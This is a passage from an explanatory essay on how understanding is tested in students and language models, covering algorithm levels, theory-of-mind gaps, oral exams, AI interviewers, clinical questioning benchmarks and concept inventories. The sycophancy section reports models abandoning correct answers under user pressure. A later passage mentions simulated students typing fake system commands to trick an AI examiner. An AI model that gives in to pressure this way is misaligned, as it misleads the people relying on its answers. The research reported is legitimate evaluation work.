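The two self-marking tests also rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on 4.5 per cent of its own examples but on 43 per cent of the answers in the automatic test. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 30.5 and 18 per cent. If both tests measured depth of understanding, we would expect more similar rankings. Some models may simply mark more strictly than others.

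### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

*Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) gave people and models the same questions, unlike the potemkin benchmark. It tested understanding of two algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, that computer science students learn. One is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last remainder before zero.

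Reid and Vempala describe five levels of understanding. The questions in the table are theirs, and the answers have been worked out here.

| Level | Example question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Find the GCD of 24 and 15. | 3 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, showing each step. | The remainders are 24, 6 and 0, so it is 6. |
| 3. Representation | Write a program that finds the GCD of any two integers. | Working code |
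| 4. Examples and explanations | Which number below 55 needs the most steps when paired with 55? | 34, which needs eight divisions |
| 5. Extending the idea | If x is greater than y, does finding the GCD of 2x and y always take more divisions than for x and y? | No. The pair 3 and 2 takes two divisions, but 6 and 2 takes one. |

Levels 4 and 5 also have versions that ask for an explanation in words. At level 4, the test-taker must explain Euclid's method to a student who struggles with algebra and remainders. At level 5, they must explain why the method takes the most steps on neighbouring numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, such as 34 and 55, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The answer is that the smaller number goes into the larger only once at every step until the last, so the remainders shrink as slowly as possible.

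Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed program could pass the first three levels. It would have only a procedure, like the students who could do long division but not say why it works.

Thirty-four students took the test, each on one of the two algorithms. The researchers excluded those who said they didn't understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. Their average scores fell steadily from the first question to the fifth. The doctoral students did better than the undergraduates on the last two questions, with no clear difference on the first three. We would expect this pattern if the levels measure depth of understanding in people.

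GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall, though they scored higher at level 5. It outscored the undergraduates at levels 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4o performed about as well as GPT-4, and both outscored GPT-3.5 on every question.

But the models did better at writing the code than at working through a calculation, while the students did better at the calculation. A person's success at a higher level is some reason to expect success at the lower ones. With these models, an examiner who saw good code or a good explanation couldn't safely skip the easier questions.

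The difference is clearer with the other algorithm, Ford–Fulkerson, which finds how much can flow through a network, such as a system of pipes, by adding one route at a time. For one question, the students and models had to give a network in which the algorithm would use exactly six routes. Six of nine students described six separate routes running side by side, and the other three didn't try. None of the models' networks needed six routes, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently explained the algorithm well in words.

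The models also sometimes argued against true statements. When GPT-3.5 had to judge whether one can find the GCD of three numbers by combining the GCDs of two pairs, it offered 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample. Its own working gave 2 by both methods, but it still said the results differed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o noticed when such counterexamples failed, then kept looking for others.

The marking scheme may have raised the models' scores for explanations. Marks were split equally between correctness, suiting the audience and being intuitive. Developers train chatbots to write clearly for whoever is asking, so two thirds of the marks rewarded something the models had been trained to do. Reid and Vempala warn against concluding that GPT-4 understands these algorithms better than undergraduates do, because the sample was small and the students may have been tired. The researchers also left out students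 who said they didn't understand, so the study doesn't show how well such students can explain an algorithm anyway.

### Missing ability or missing hint

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The results also don't show whether a model that explains an idea but fails to use it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't apply it. Researchers have studied this difference in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want.

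*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

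| Model | Does she know? (%) | What will she do? (%) | Was it reasonable? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 nearly always answered that the character didn't know, but often predicted that the character would act as if they did. People who answered the questions on 50 of the stories were much more consistent.

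The scores for the first question may overstate the models' understanding. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 per cent, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1, which suggests that a tendency to answer "no" can produce a high score. Adding stories in which the character does know would reveal this tendency. The last question has the opposite bias, since the right answer is always that the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 15.3 per cent because it usually judged the behaviour unreasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of this question on three models, and none scored above 30 per cent.

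They also tried giving hints. In one version, the prompt included the model's own answer to the question about what the character knew, as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and its score for judging that behaviour rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2 per cent on judgement. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. When they combined the reminder with an instruction to think about what each person was aware of, three models averaged 94 to 97 per cent across the three questions.

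In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß investigated whether such gaps arise because models lack an ability or fail to use it. They tested three fairly small models on these stories and three other benchmarks. On the stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Adding brief training on a related question and its answer, just before each test question, raised it to 69.7 per cent.

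So most of the improvement came from the reminder, without any change to the model's values. The simplest explanation is that the model could often work out what an unaware person would do, but didn't treat the person's awareness as relevant without the reminder. Gick and Holyoak's readers were in a similar position before they got their hint.

Other results are harder to explain this way. When the researchers put a related question and its answer in the prompt, Llama's score for predicting behaviour rose from 28.9 to 66.0 per cent, but its score for judgements fell from 26.2 to 14.0. If the example had taught the model to take people's beliefs into account, both scores should have risen. The model may instead have learned something about which kind of answer to choose.

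Hints also helped much less on DynToM, a benchmark about people whose beliefs and feelings change over time. The researchers gave the models a table of each character's mental states, so the models didn't have to work them out. Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 42.2 per cent of the questions correctly, Llama 22.0 per cent and GPT-oss-20B 14.5 per cent. With seven or eight options per question, guessing would score about 13 per cent. These models either couldn't reason about the changes or needed some other kind of help.

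Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can do better than their ordinary scores suggest, but that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. A failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing either, since another prompt might work.

If the prompt includes a reminder about Mary's awareness, the question no longer tests application in Bloom and colleagues' sense. A model that succeeds only with the reminder can carry out the reasoning but can't be relied on to start it. This matters in practice because someone who asks a chatbot for advice about Mary won't usually know which reminder to give.

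### Application in the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin benchmark or Reid and Vempala's test on the models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence is from *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models apply knowledge when the knowledge stays the same. In ordinary exams, questions that make knowledge harder to apply often need more specialised facts too, so a model may fail them because it doesn't know the facts.

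The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort 7,340 questions from Korean benchmarks, many taken from professional and technical exams. In 61.1 per cent of them, the answer was just the fact or rule the test-taker had to recall. They then took harder questions, listed the facts and rules behind each one, and had GPT-5.5 write new questions that used only those rules but made them more difficult to apply.

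Suppose a shop must refund faulty goods returned within 30 days, but not goods it sold as damaged. In a moderately difficult question, a customer returns a faulty kettle after three weeks, and the test-taker has to see that the refund rule covers the case. In a harder question, the shop sold the kettle as dented and its heating element later failed, so both rules seem to apply and the test-taker has to decide which to follow.

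GPT-5.5 also checked the questions, and a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, tried to answer them. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-5-nano got wrong and that people then approved, which left 287 of the 1,964 candidates. Thirty of the original questions had led to new ones at both levels of difficulty, which allows a comparison of the two levels with the knowledge held fixed.

| Model | Moderate application (%) | Harder application (%) |
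|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7 | 58.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| A.X K1 | 51.7 | 21.7 |

The other three models also scored lower on the harder questions. There were only 30 original questions, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's drop could be due to chance, and a few awkward questions could have lowered several models' scores at once. Still, seven of the eight models did worse and none did better.

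Kim and colleagues then supplied the relevant facts in the prompt. On the full set of questions, this brought every model but one to at least 83.3 per cent on the moderate questions, but the models still made more errors on the harder ones. When the prompt also explained how the rules were related, for example which was the principle and which the exception, all eight models improved on the harder questions, by between 2.9 and 15.3 points. As with Mary's chips, part of the difficulty was seeing how the facts already given applied to the case.

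GPT-6.1 Sol's results show that a large gap between easier and harder application isn't inevitable, though it may have had an advantage because an earlier model from the same company wrote and checked the questions. None of the models had to explain the rules, so the test doesn't show whether a good explanation from a current model predicts correct use. To find out, an examiner could ask the model to explain each rule before giving it the cases, and set the same task for students who had just learned the rules.

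## What does questioning in conversation add?

In a written explanation, the writer decides how much to explain. If a student writes that a steel ship floats "because its weight is spread out", the marker can't tell whether the student has the right idea but has put it badly. In an oral exam, the examiner can ask what the phrase means. The examiner can also ask for reasons, change a condition to see whether the answer changes, or suggest something false to see whether the student objects.

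### A short viva on floating

An object floats when the water it pushes aside weighs as much as the object. An examiner might ask the following questions to test whether a student understands this.

| Examiner's question | A good answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Why does a steel ship float when a steel bolt sinks? | The hollow hull pushes aside enough water to match the ship's weight. The bolt is too small for its weight to do that. | Explaining the idea, though many textbooks give this answer |
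| You said the weight is "spread out". Would a flat steel plate of the same weight float? | No. The ship's sides matter because they keep water out of the hull. | Whether there is an idea behind a vague phrase |
| The ship sails from the sea into a freshwater lake. Does it sit higher or lower? | Slightly lower. Fresh water is less dense, so the hull has to push more of it aside. | Using the idea when a condition changes |
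| Gravity is weaker on the Moon, so the ship would float higher in a pool there, wouldn't it? | No. The ship and the water would both weigh less, in the same proportion. | Resisting a false suggestion |
| It would sit lower in a pool of oil, though, wouldn't it? | Yes, because oil is less dense than water. | Whether the student just rejects every suggestion |
| How could you make the bolt float without changing its weight? | Hammer it into a thin bowl. | Using the idea to design something |

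The second question makes sense only if the student has used that phrase. A written exam could include the other five, but the examiner couldn't skip the easy ones for a strong student or spend ten minutes on the one that went wrong.

### How reliable vivas are

The same freedom makes vivas hard to compare. *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* (Brownlie) describes research on Norwegian secondary schools in which the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. Examiners also differ in strictness, and this alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions in a British clinical examination for doctors, according to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026).

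Many medical schools have therefore adopted the structured viva, in which examiners ask prepared questions and follow an agreed marking scheme. Abuzied and Nabag (2023), in *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, reviewed 24 studies of this format. They could pool results statistically only for acceptability, because too few studies had measured validity or reliability (how consistent the marks are). Across 12 studies, 79.8 per cent of students found the structured viva acceptable, though the studies differed widely.

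In the individual studies, reliability was higher with structure. One reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a traditional one. Alpha usually lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means the parts of a test rank students consistently. A 1989 study found a reliability of 0.7 to 0.8 when examiners used a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 when they didn't. Multiple-choice tests usually had a reliability above 0.8.

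The evidence on validity is weaker. In one study, marks in a structured viva correlated at 0.52 with marks in a multiple-choice test. Abuzied and Nabag count this in the viva's favour, but if a viva shows something that a written test can't, we shouldn't expect the two to agree closely. In another study, marks in a written theory exam correlated at 0.44 with marks in a structured viva and at 0.20 with marks in a traditional one. The reported significance levels imply that only about 50 students took part, so the difference could be due to chance.

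In *The validity, reliability, academic integrity and integration of oral assessments*, Nallaya, Gentili and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 studies from higher education and concluded that an oral assessment's validity, reliability and ability to prevent cheating depend on how well teachers design and run it.

Structure also has a drawback. In *Comparison of Structured and Conventional Viva Voce in Pharmacology Teaching*, a 2026 study of medical students, the average mark was 5.36 in the structured viva and 4.64 in the conventional one. The students thought the structured version was better organised and less biased, but some complained that it left little room to explore a topic in depth. If examiners script every question, a viva adds little to a written exam.

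Vivas can also measure confidence or fluency instead of understanding. A nervous student who understands why things float may do worse than a confident one who doesn't. Brownlie cites a German study in which university students felt more anxious in oral exams than in written ones, and points out that people speaking a second language may need more time to express what they know.

### Why universities brought vivas back

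Some American colleges moved to oral exams during the COVID-19 pandemic because they worried about online cheating, and interest has grown since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026). Teachers now describe students who hand in perfect take-home essays but can't explain them. Chris Schaffer at Cornell University requires his biomedical engineering students to defend their written problem sets in 20-minute sessions, and only the defence counts towards the grade. More than 30 universities in Australasia, Europe and South-east Asia have used "interactive oral assessments" since 2015, according to Times Higher Education.

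Several of Schaffer's students were nervous at first but ended up preferring the oral exam. These impressions come from one class and don't show that the marks were more accurate. Oral exams also aren't AI-proof, since a student can use a chatbot to rehearse convincing answers, as Brownlie notes.

The main obstacle is the examiner's time. Challen and Zilles cite a teacher who spent twenty hours examining forty students. To save this time, Panos Ipeirotis at New York University used an AI examiner that speaks in a cloned voice and bases its questions on the student's answers. One student said that it paused oddly and asked several questions at once. Challen and Zilles built a typed version and tried it in a course with 11 students. It covered three topics in twenty minutes and cost about 25 cents per student.

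### Interviewing a model

If an AI program can examine a student, it can also examine another program. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, had GPT-4o interview six models, including GPT-4o itself. (This is a different team from the one behind KLEAR.)

The interviewer first alters a benchmark question so that the model can't repeat a memorized answer. In mathematics, it replaces a number with an unknown or leaves out a detail. For example, "There were 5 chocolates and you ate 1" becomes "you ate x", and the answer changes from 4 to 5 − x. If the model's answer or working is wrong, the interviewer comments on the mistake without giving the solution, and the model tries again. Finally, the interviewer asks a follow-up question, such as how the model worked out a particular rate.

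The table gives the percentage of 500 mathematics problems that each model solved.

| Model | Original question | Altered question | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
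| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 14.0 | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered questions, but contamination is only one possible reason. The interviewer also marked the reasoning, so a model could lose credit for a faulty step even when its answer was correct. An unknown or a missing detail may also make a problem harder.

Kim and colleagues tested the alteration separately by training small models on the test questions. One, OLMoE, then solved 84 per cent of the original questions but only 8 per cent of the altered ones. A version trained on other problems from the same benchmark solved 10 per cent of the originals and 5 per cent of the altered ones. The alteration therefore removed nearly all the benefit of seeing the test. But the version that hadn't seen the test also lost half its score, which contamination can't explain.

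The gains from feedback are also hard to interpret. Only wrong answers got another try, so scores couldn't fall, and some models might have improved if the interviewer had just told them to try again. The feedback also contains some of the interviewer's knowledge. GPT-3.5 solved more than four times as many problems after two rounds as it had at first, but we can't tell how much of that improvement came from GPT-4o's comments, just as a teacher who helps a student through a problem can't easily tell how much the help contributed.

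The interviewer can adapt its follow-up questions but doesn't always use them well. GPT-4o answered 99 per cent of them correctly when it had solved the mathematics problem and 17 per cent when it had not. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the interviewer asked for a rationale after a success and for clarification after a failure. Still, an examiner learns little from a question that a model almost always answers correctly after solving the problem. Changing a condition, as in the question about the freshwater lake, would give the model more opportunity to fail.

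### When the model has to ask the questions

When a medical consultation is used as a test, the person being tested asks the questions. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used this format in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* to build CRAFT-MD, a test based on 2,000 written medical cases. The model under test plays the doctor. A second model, which has the case notes, plays the patient and answers in everyday language. When the doctor has to give a diagnosis without a list of options, a third model marks the diagnosis.

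GPT-4 was right 82.0 per cent of the time when it had the full written case and four options to choose from. When it had to question the patient first, its accuracy fell to 62.7 per cent. Without the options, its accuracy fell from 48.6 per cent with the full case to 26.4 per cent with questioning.

GPT-4 may have failed to obtain the important facts, or obtained them but failed to put them together. To find out which, Johri and colleagues condensed what the patient had revealed into one paragraph and gave GPT-4 that instead of the conversation. Its accuracy with the four options rose to 66.9 per cent, recovering about 4 of the 19 lost points. Most of the loss therefore probably came from failing to obtain the facts.

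Newer models show the same weakness. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-choice diagnosis was right in 69 per cent of cases when it had full information and 35 per cent when it had to ask for it. The models they tested often settled on an early idea or stopped asking too soon, as doctors sometimes do. In *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), 15 models lost 13 to 39 points of accuracy. Their accuracy also varied by 7 or 8 points depending on how educated the simulated patient sounded, although the medical facts were the same.

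In the most recent test, the largest difference is also between having the facts and having to ask for them. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) adapts 1,000 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model starts with a one-sentence referral and can ask up to 50 questions or request tests, whose results come from the original records. A diagnosis counts as successful if it names at least the right type of disease. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 83.9 per cent of cases when it had the complete record and 47.4 per cent when it had to ask. All seven models did worse when they had to ask, by between 24.8 and 36.5 percentage points.

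Ravenda and colleagues then removed the diagnoses from the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best questioner, and gave the rest to the other models. Llama 4 Scout's success rate rose from 23.6 to 48.0 per cent. GPT-6 Luna reached 56.3 per cent, slightly above the 54.4 per cent that GLM achieved with its own questions. These models could often use the answers to good questions that they hadn't asked.

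A written case therefore works much like Gick and Holyoak's hint, because someone has already picked out the facts that matter. Making the model ask questions removes this help. But the resulting drop in score is hard to judge without scores from doctors, who would also do worse with less information. The complete records include test results that may point straight to the diagnosis. Some of the published cases may also be in the models' training data, and a complete record gives a model more to recognise.

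### Agreeing with a mistaken examiner

A false suggestion is a good test of a student because someone who understands an idea has a reason to reject it. A language model can accept one for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

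*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when given a false counter-claim. A plausible argument makes a wrong suggestion more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of suggesting a wrong answer. The most effective included a justification that another model had written when it made the same mistake. This reduced performance by 34 per cent on average, compared with 11 and 7 per cent for the other two.

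However, changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. An examiner who asks "Are you sure?" often does so because the answer is wrong, so a sensible student will check. To tell good judgement from mere agreement, the examiner has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones.

Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, did this with two physics problems and 17 combinations of OpenAI models and reasoning settings. One problem asks for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp one metre high. The best answer, 3.4 metres per second, comes from treating the ball as a rolling hollow sphere. Treating it as a solid sphere gives 3.7, and ignoring the rolling gives 4.4.

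The researchers wrote one of these answers into the chat as if the model had already given it, then had the user argue for another. They tried every pair of answers in both orders, ten times each. For two answers x and y, their measure of sycophancy is

the smaller of P(the model switches from x to y) and P(the model switches from y to x).

A model that has learned that x is better will switch to x but not away from it, so one of the probabilities will be low. A model that follows the user either way will score 1. GPT-4.1 always switched between the hollow-ball and solid-ball answers to match the user's preference. It also always switched from the answer that ignored rolling to the solid-ball answer, but never the other way. It had evidently learned that rolling matters, but not whether a basketball is hollow or solid.

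The second problem shows a ball on a string, seen from above, and asks which path the ball takes when the string breaks. GPT-5-nano agreed with the user every time, at every reasoning setting. GPT-5 at its highest setting was right 77.5 per cent of the time when asked directly and 79.5 per cent after the rebuttals. Its sycophancy score was only 0.06. At its lowest setting, GPT-5 accepted a correct rebuttal only 15 per cent of the time. Two problems are too few to rank the models, and a model might defend its own answer differently from one written by someone else. But the method of swapping the two answers would work for almost any multiple-choice question.

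Later work suggests that strong pressure can still mislead some models about work they are able to check. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in many bridges. A simulated student presented a correct solution but insisted that it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct solution in 1.6 to 50.0 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

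This is a serious failure in a tutor, but the result doesn't show how much of it the pressure caused. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't show the models the same correct work with a neutral question, and some models may find fault with correct work even when nobody urges them to.

Researchers disagree about whether a challenge that offers no new information can also help. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges make models abandon correct answers but don't help them fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that they can lead to corrections if the model has room to reason before it answers again. An examiner who demands a one-word reply may therefore see a model give in when, with room to reason, it would have found its mistake or confirmed its answer.

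Instructions also affect how often a model gives in. In *FIGS* (2026), telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though it also made most of them colder towards the user. An examiner who reports how often a model gave in should therefore also report its instructions and the length of reply it was allowed.

### Marking the conversation

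A student who doesn't understand a topic often hesitates or contradicts themselves, so an examiner can see where to question them further. Models usually remain fluent even when they don't understand. In the problem about the ball on a string, all the models correctly explained that the ball would leave along a tangent, a straight line that touches the circle at the point where the string broke. But many chose the wrong path on the diagram, often without expressing any doubt. An examiner who heard only the explanation would have missed the error.

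An interviewer's questions can supply ideas the student lacks. Challen and Zilles designed their marking scheme to account for this. To get full credit for describing the Turing test, a student has to mention the interrogator, the human and the machine after only a general prompt. A student who does so only when asked "who participates in the test?" gets partial credit, and one who just repeats the interviewer's words gets none. One model conducts the conversation without seeing the answers, and a second marks it. Even so, after reviewing the transcripts, the researchers found they needed to do more to keep the marker from crediting students with the interviewer's ideas.

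A model may need only a small hint to succeed. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5-mini never chose the best answer to the basketball problem in 40 direct attempts. After seeing two candidate answers with their justifications, it chose the better one every time. It may have already known how rolling affects speed and needed a reminder, or it may have learned this from the justifications. A marking scheme that records how much help the model received at least distinguishes this success from an unaided one.

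The examiner may also be wrong. People who checked GPT-4o's work as an interviewer judged about 90 per cent of it correct. It sometimes criticised a point that the model being interviewed had got right, repeated the same feedback or treated the reference solution as the only valid one. These errors clustered, so most interviews were sound throughout but a few went wrong repeatedly. Accuracy over three turns was only 4 per cent lower than over one, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to about 73 per cent (0.9³).

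Using a single AI examiner removes differences between examiners, but that examiner can make the same mistake with everyone. In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the patient, marked the diagnoses and was also one of the seven models under test. Mohamed and colleagues found that their AI marker agreed with the majority view of three doctors in 88 to 90 per cent of cases.

Challen and Zilles tested their examiner on simulated students, but a model told to play an ignorant student kept using knowledge the student was supposed to lack. So they invented a scientific method, the Korvath Procedure, that could not have been in any model's training data. All 11 simulated students then got the expected grades, including six who knew nothing and tried tricks such as demanding the answers or typing fake system commands. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had revised the system until it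 produced these grades, so it might do less well against new tricks.

Examiners of models have one advantage over examiners of people. They can copy a conversation and continue it in two ways, for example by suggesting in one that a ship would float higher on the Moon and in the other that it would float at the same depth. A student would still remember the first suggestion when hearing the second.

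Examiners can also repeat the interview to see how much the result varies. Kim and colleagues ran their interview five times under each of several conditions. For factual questions, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.4 points on the first answer to 0.8 on the fifth. For mathematics, it rose from 3.6 to 7.0, mainly because the models sometimes solved a hard problem after feedback and sometimes didn't. A longer interview can therefore give a less repeatable score, and one interview is a poor basis for ranking two models only a few points apart.

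## Do a model's wrong answers reveal misconceptions?

A teacher with 200 students can't interview them all. As a partial substitute, physics teachers questioned some students at length, noted the mistakes that kept coming up, and used them as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test called a concept inventory. The test gives a teacher some idea of what a student believes, as well as how many questions the student got wrong. Researchers have begun to read language models' wrong answers in the same way, although a model may choose a wrong option for reasons that have nothing to do with the belief behind it.

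### How researchers build an inventory

The best-known inventory grew out of an earlier mechanics test from Arizona State University. Halloun and Hestenes (1985) describe that test in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*. Over three years, they gave versions of it to more than 1,000 college students. The early versions asked for written answers, and the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions became the distractors in the final version.

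They then checked the test in several ways. Professors and graduate students commented on drafts, and 11 graduate students who took the test agreed on every correct answer. Interviews with 22 beginners showed that they understood the questions and the options. In interviews, students almost always repeated their written answers, could usually give reasons for them and weren't easily persuaded to change them, which suggests that the answers reflected stable beliefs. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a measure of reliability similar to Cronbach's alpha, was 0.86 before the course and 0.89 after it.

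In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) kept about half of the questions and added a list of 28 misconceptions, each matched to the wrong options that suggest it. Teachers try to keep the questions private, so here is a new one like those on Newton's third law. A terrier runs into a sleeping mastiff. While the dogs are touching, how do their pushes on each other compare?

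| Option | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|
| The mastiff pushes harder. | Heavier bodies exert greater forces. |
| The terrier pushes harder. | The more active body exerts the greater force. |
| Only the terrier pushes. | A body at rest is just in the way and exerts no force. |
| They push equally hard. | The student is using the third law, or guessed. |

Hestenes and colleagues trace the first two mistakes to a single idea, which they call the dominance principle. Students see an interaction as a struggle in which the stronger side exerts more force. This is one of the last misconceptions to disappear. Of 16 new physics graduate students interviewed, three still didn't understand the third law.

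A student's choice on a single question is weak evidence of understanding or misconception. When Swackhamer interviewed 20 school students, those who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students quite often chose the right one for a wrong reason. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat all but the highest scores as an upper limit on what a student understands. One question about combining forces failed completely because students could also reach the right answer through the mistaken dominance principle. Hestenes and colleagues left two other questions out of the inventory because students misread them more often than not. Many of the graduate students also misread English text, usually by overlooking small words such as prepositions.

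### Reciting and calculating

The inventory's most quoted result concerns Newton's third law. *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) reports that in a typical university physics course, nearly 80 per cent of students could state the law at the beginning, but less than 15 per cent fully understood it at the end. The figures come from one course, and Hestenes doesn't say what counted as full understanding. The 1992 inventory has four questions on the law, so a student who missed just one may have fallen short. Even so, asking only for the law's wording would have badly misled a teacher. Hestenes thinks students often respond to the form of technical language rather than its meaning, so the inventory uses as little of it as possible.

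Eric Mazur of Harvard University was shocked by his own students' scores. He interviewed more than 100 of them and confirmed that they had real trouble with the concepts behind the questions they had missed. Mazur (1992) asked in *Qualitative versus quantitative reasoning* whether physics teachers were teaching the right thing. He also compared conventional problems with conceptual ones on the same topic. *Lillian C. McDermott*, an account of that physicist's research at the University of Washington, reports that students who could use Kirchhoff's rules to find the currents and voltages in complicated circuits often did poorly on qualitative questions about much simpler ones.

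For a pair of this kind, we could first ask for the current in one branch of a circuit with two batteries and five resistors. A student who has practised the method can set up and solve the equations. For the conceptual question, we could describe two identical bulbs, A and B, connected in series to a battery, with a wire and an open switch running around B, and ask what happens to A when someone closes the switch. The current bypasses B, which goes out, and A gets brighter because it receives the battery's full voltage. If the battery supplies 12 volts and each bulb has a resistance of 6 ohms, the current through A rises from 1 to 2 amperes.

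A student who thinks a battery always supplies the same current will say that A doesn't change. This belief was one of the two most common and persistent difficulties in the Washington research. The other was the belief that a circuit uses up current, which would make the first bulb brighter than the second even with the switch open. People who made this mistake could often state that current is conserved.

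### Wrong rules that give right answers

Arithmetic has an advantage here because the digits of a wrong answer can reveal the wrong rule behind it. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published an analysis of children's subtraction based on a computer program called BUGGY. They called a precisely defined faulty version of a procedure a "bug". Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain in *Repair Theory* that if a pupil has a certain bug, one can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it reproduced the answers to a whole test, which ruled out most random slips.

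The table shows two faulty rules. A pupil who follows the first always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. A pupil who follows the second borrows ten when the top digit is too small but forgets to reduce the next column by one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without reducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 − 32 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
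| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 − 26 | 38 | 42 | 48 |

Both pupils would get full marks on a test made up of problems like the first. The second problem shows that something is wrong, but both rules give 25, so the teacher can't tell which one a pupil is using. Only the third problem gives different answers under the two rules. An examiner who wants to identify a misconception therefore has to choose questions on which different wrong ideas lead to different answers.

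The assumption that people misunderstand things in a few regular ways is only roughly true, even for children's subtraction. VanLehn wrote in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that the BUGGY studies found "a surprisingly large variety of bugs". Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs could not explain the errors of about half the children they analysed.

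Brown and VanLehn tried to explain why some bugs occur and others don't. They suggested that a pupil who has learned only part of a procedure gets stuck, for example when borrowing from a zero, and invents a way to carry on. Their theory had to generate every bug that teachers see but no "star-bugs", rules so absurd that experts agree no pupil would follow them. In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, they were trying to work out F_h, the set of human misunderstandings, for subtraction. A language model might follow a rule that these experts would have dismissed as a star-bug.

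A pupil can also pass tests for years using his own rules. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old who had studied from a programme of worksheets and tests since second grade. Pupils needed at least 80 per cent to pass a test. Benny had passed more units than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

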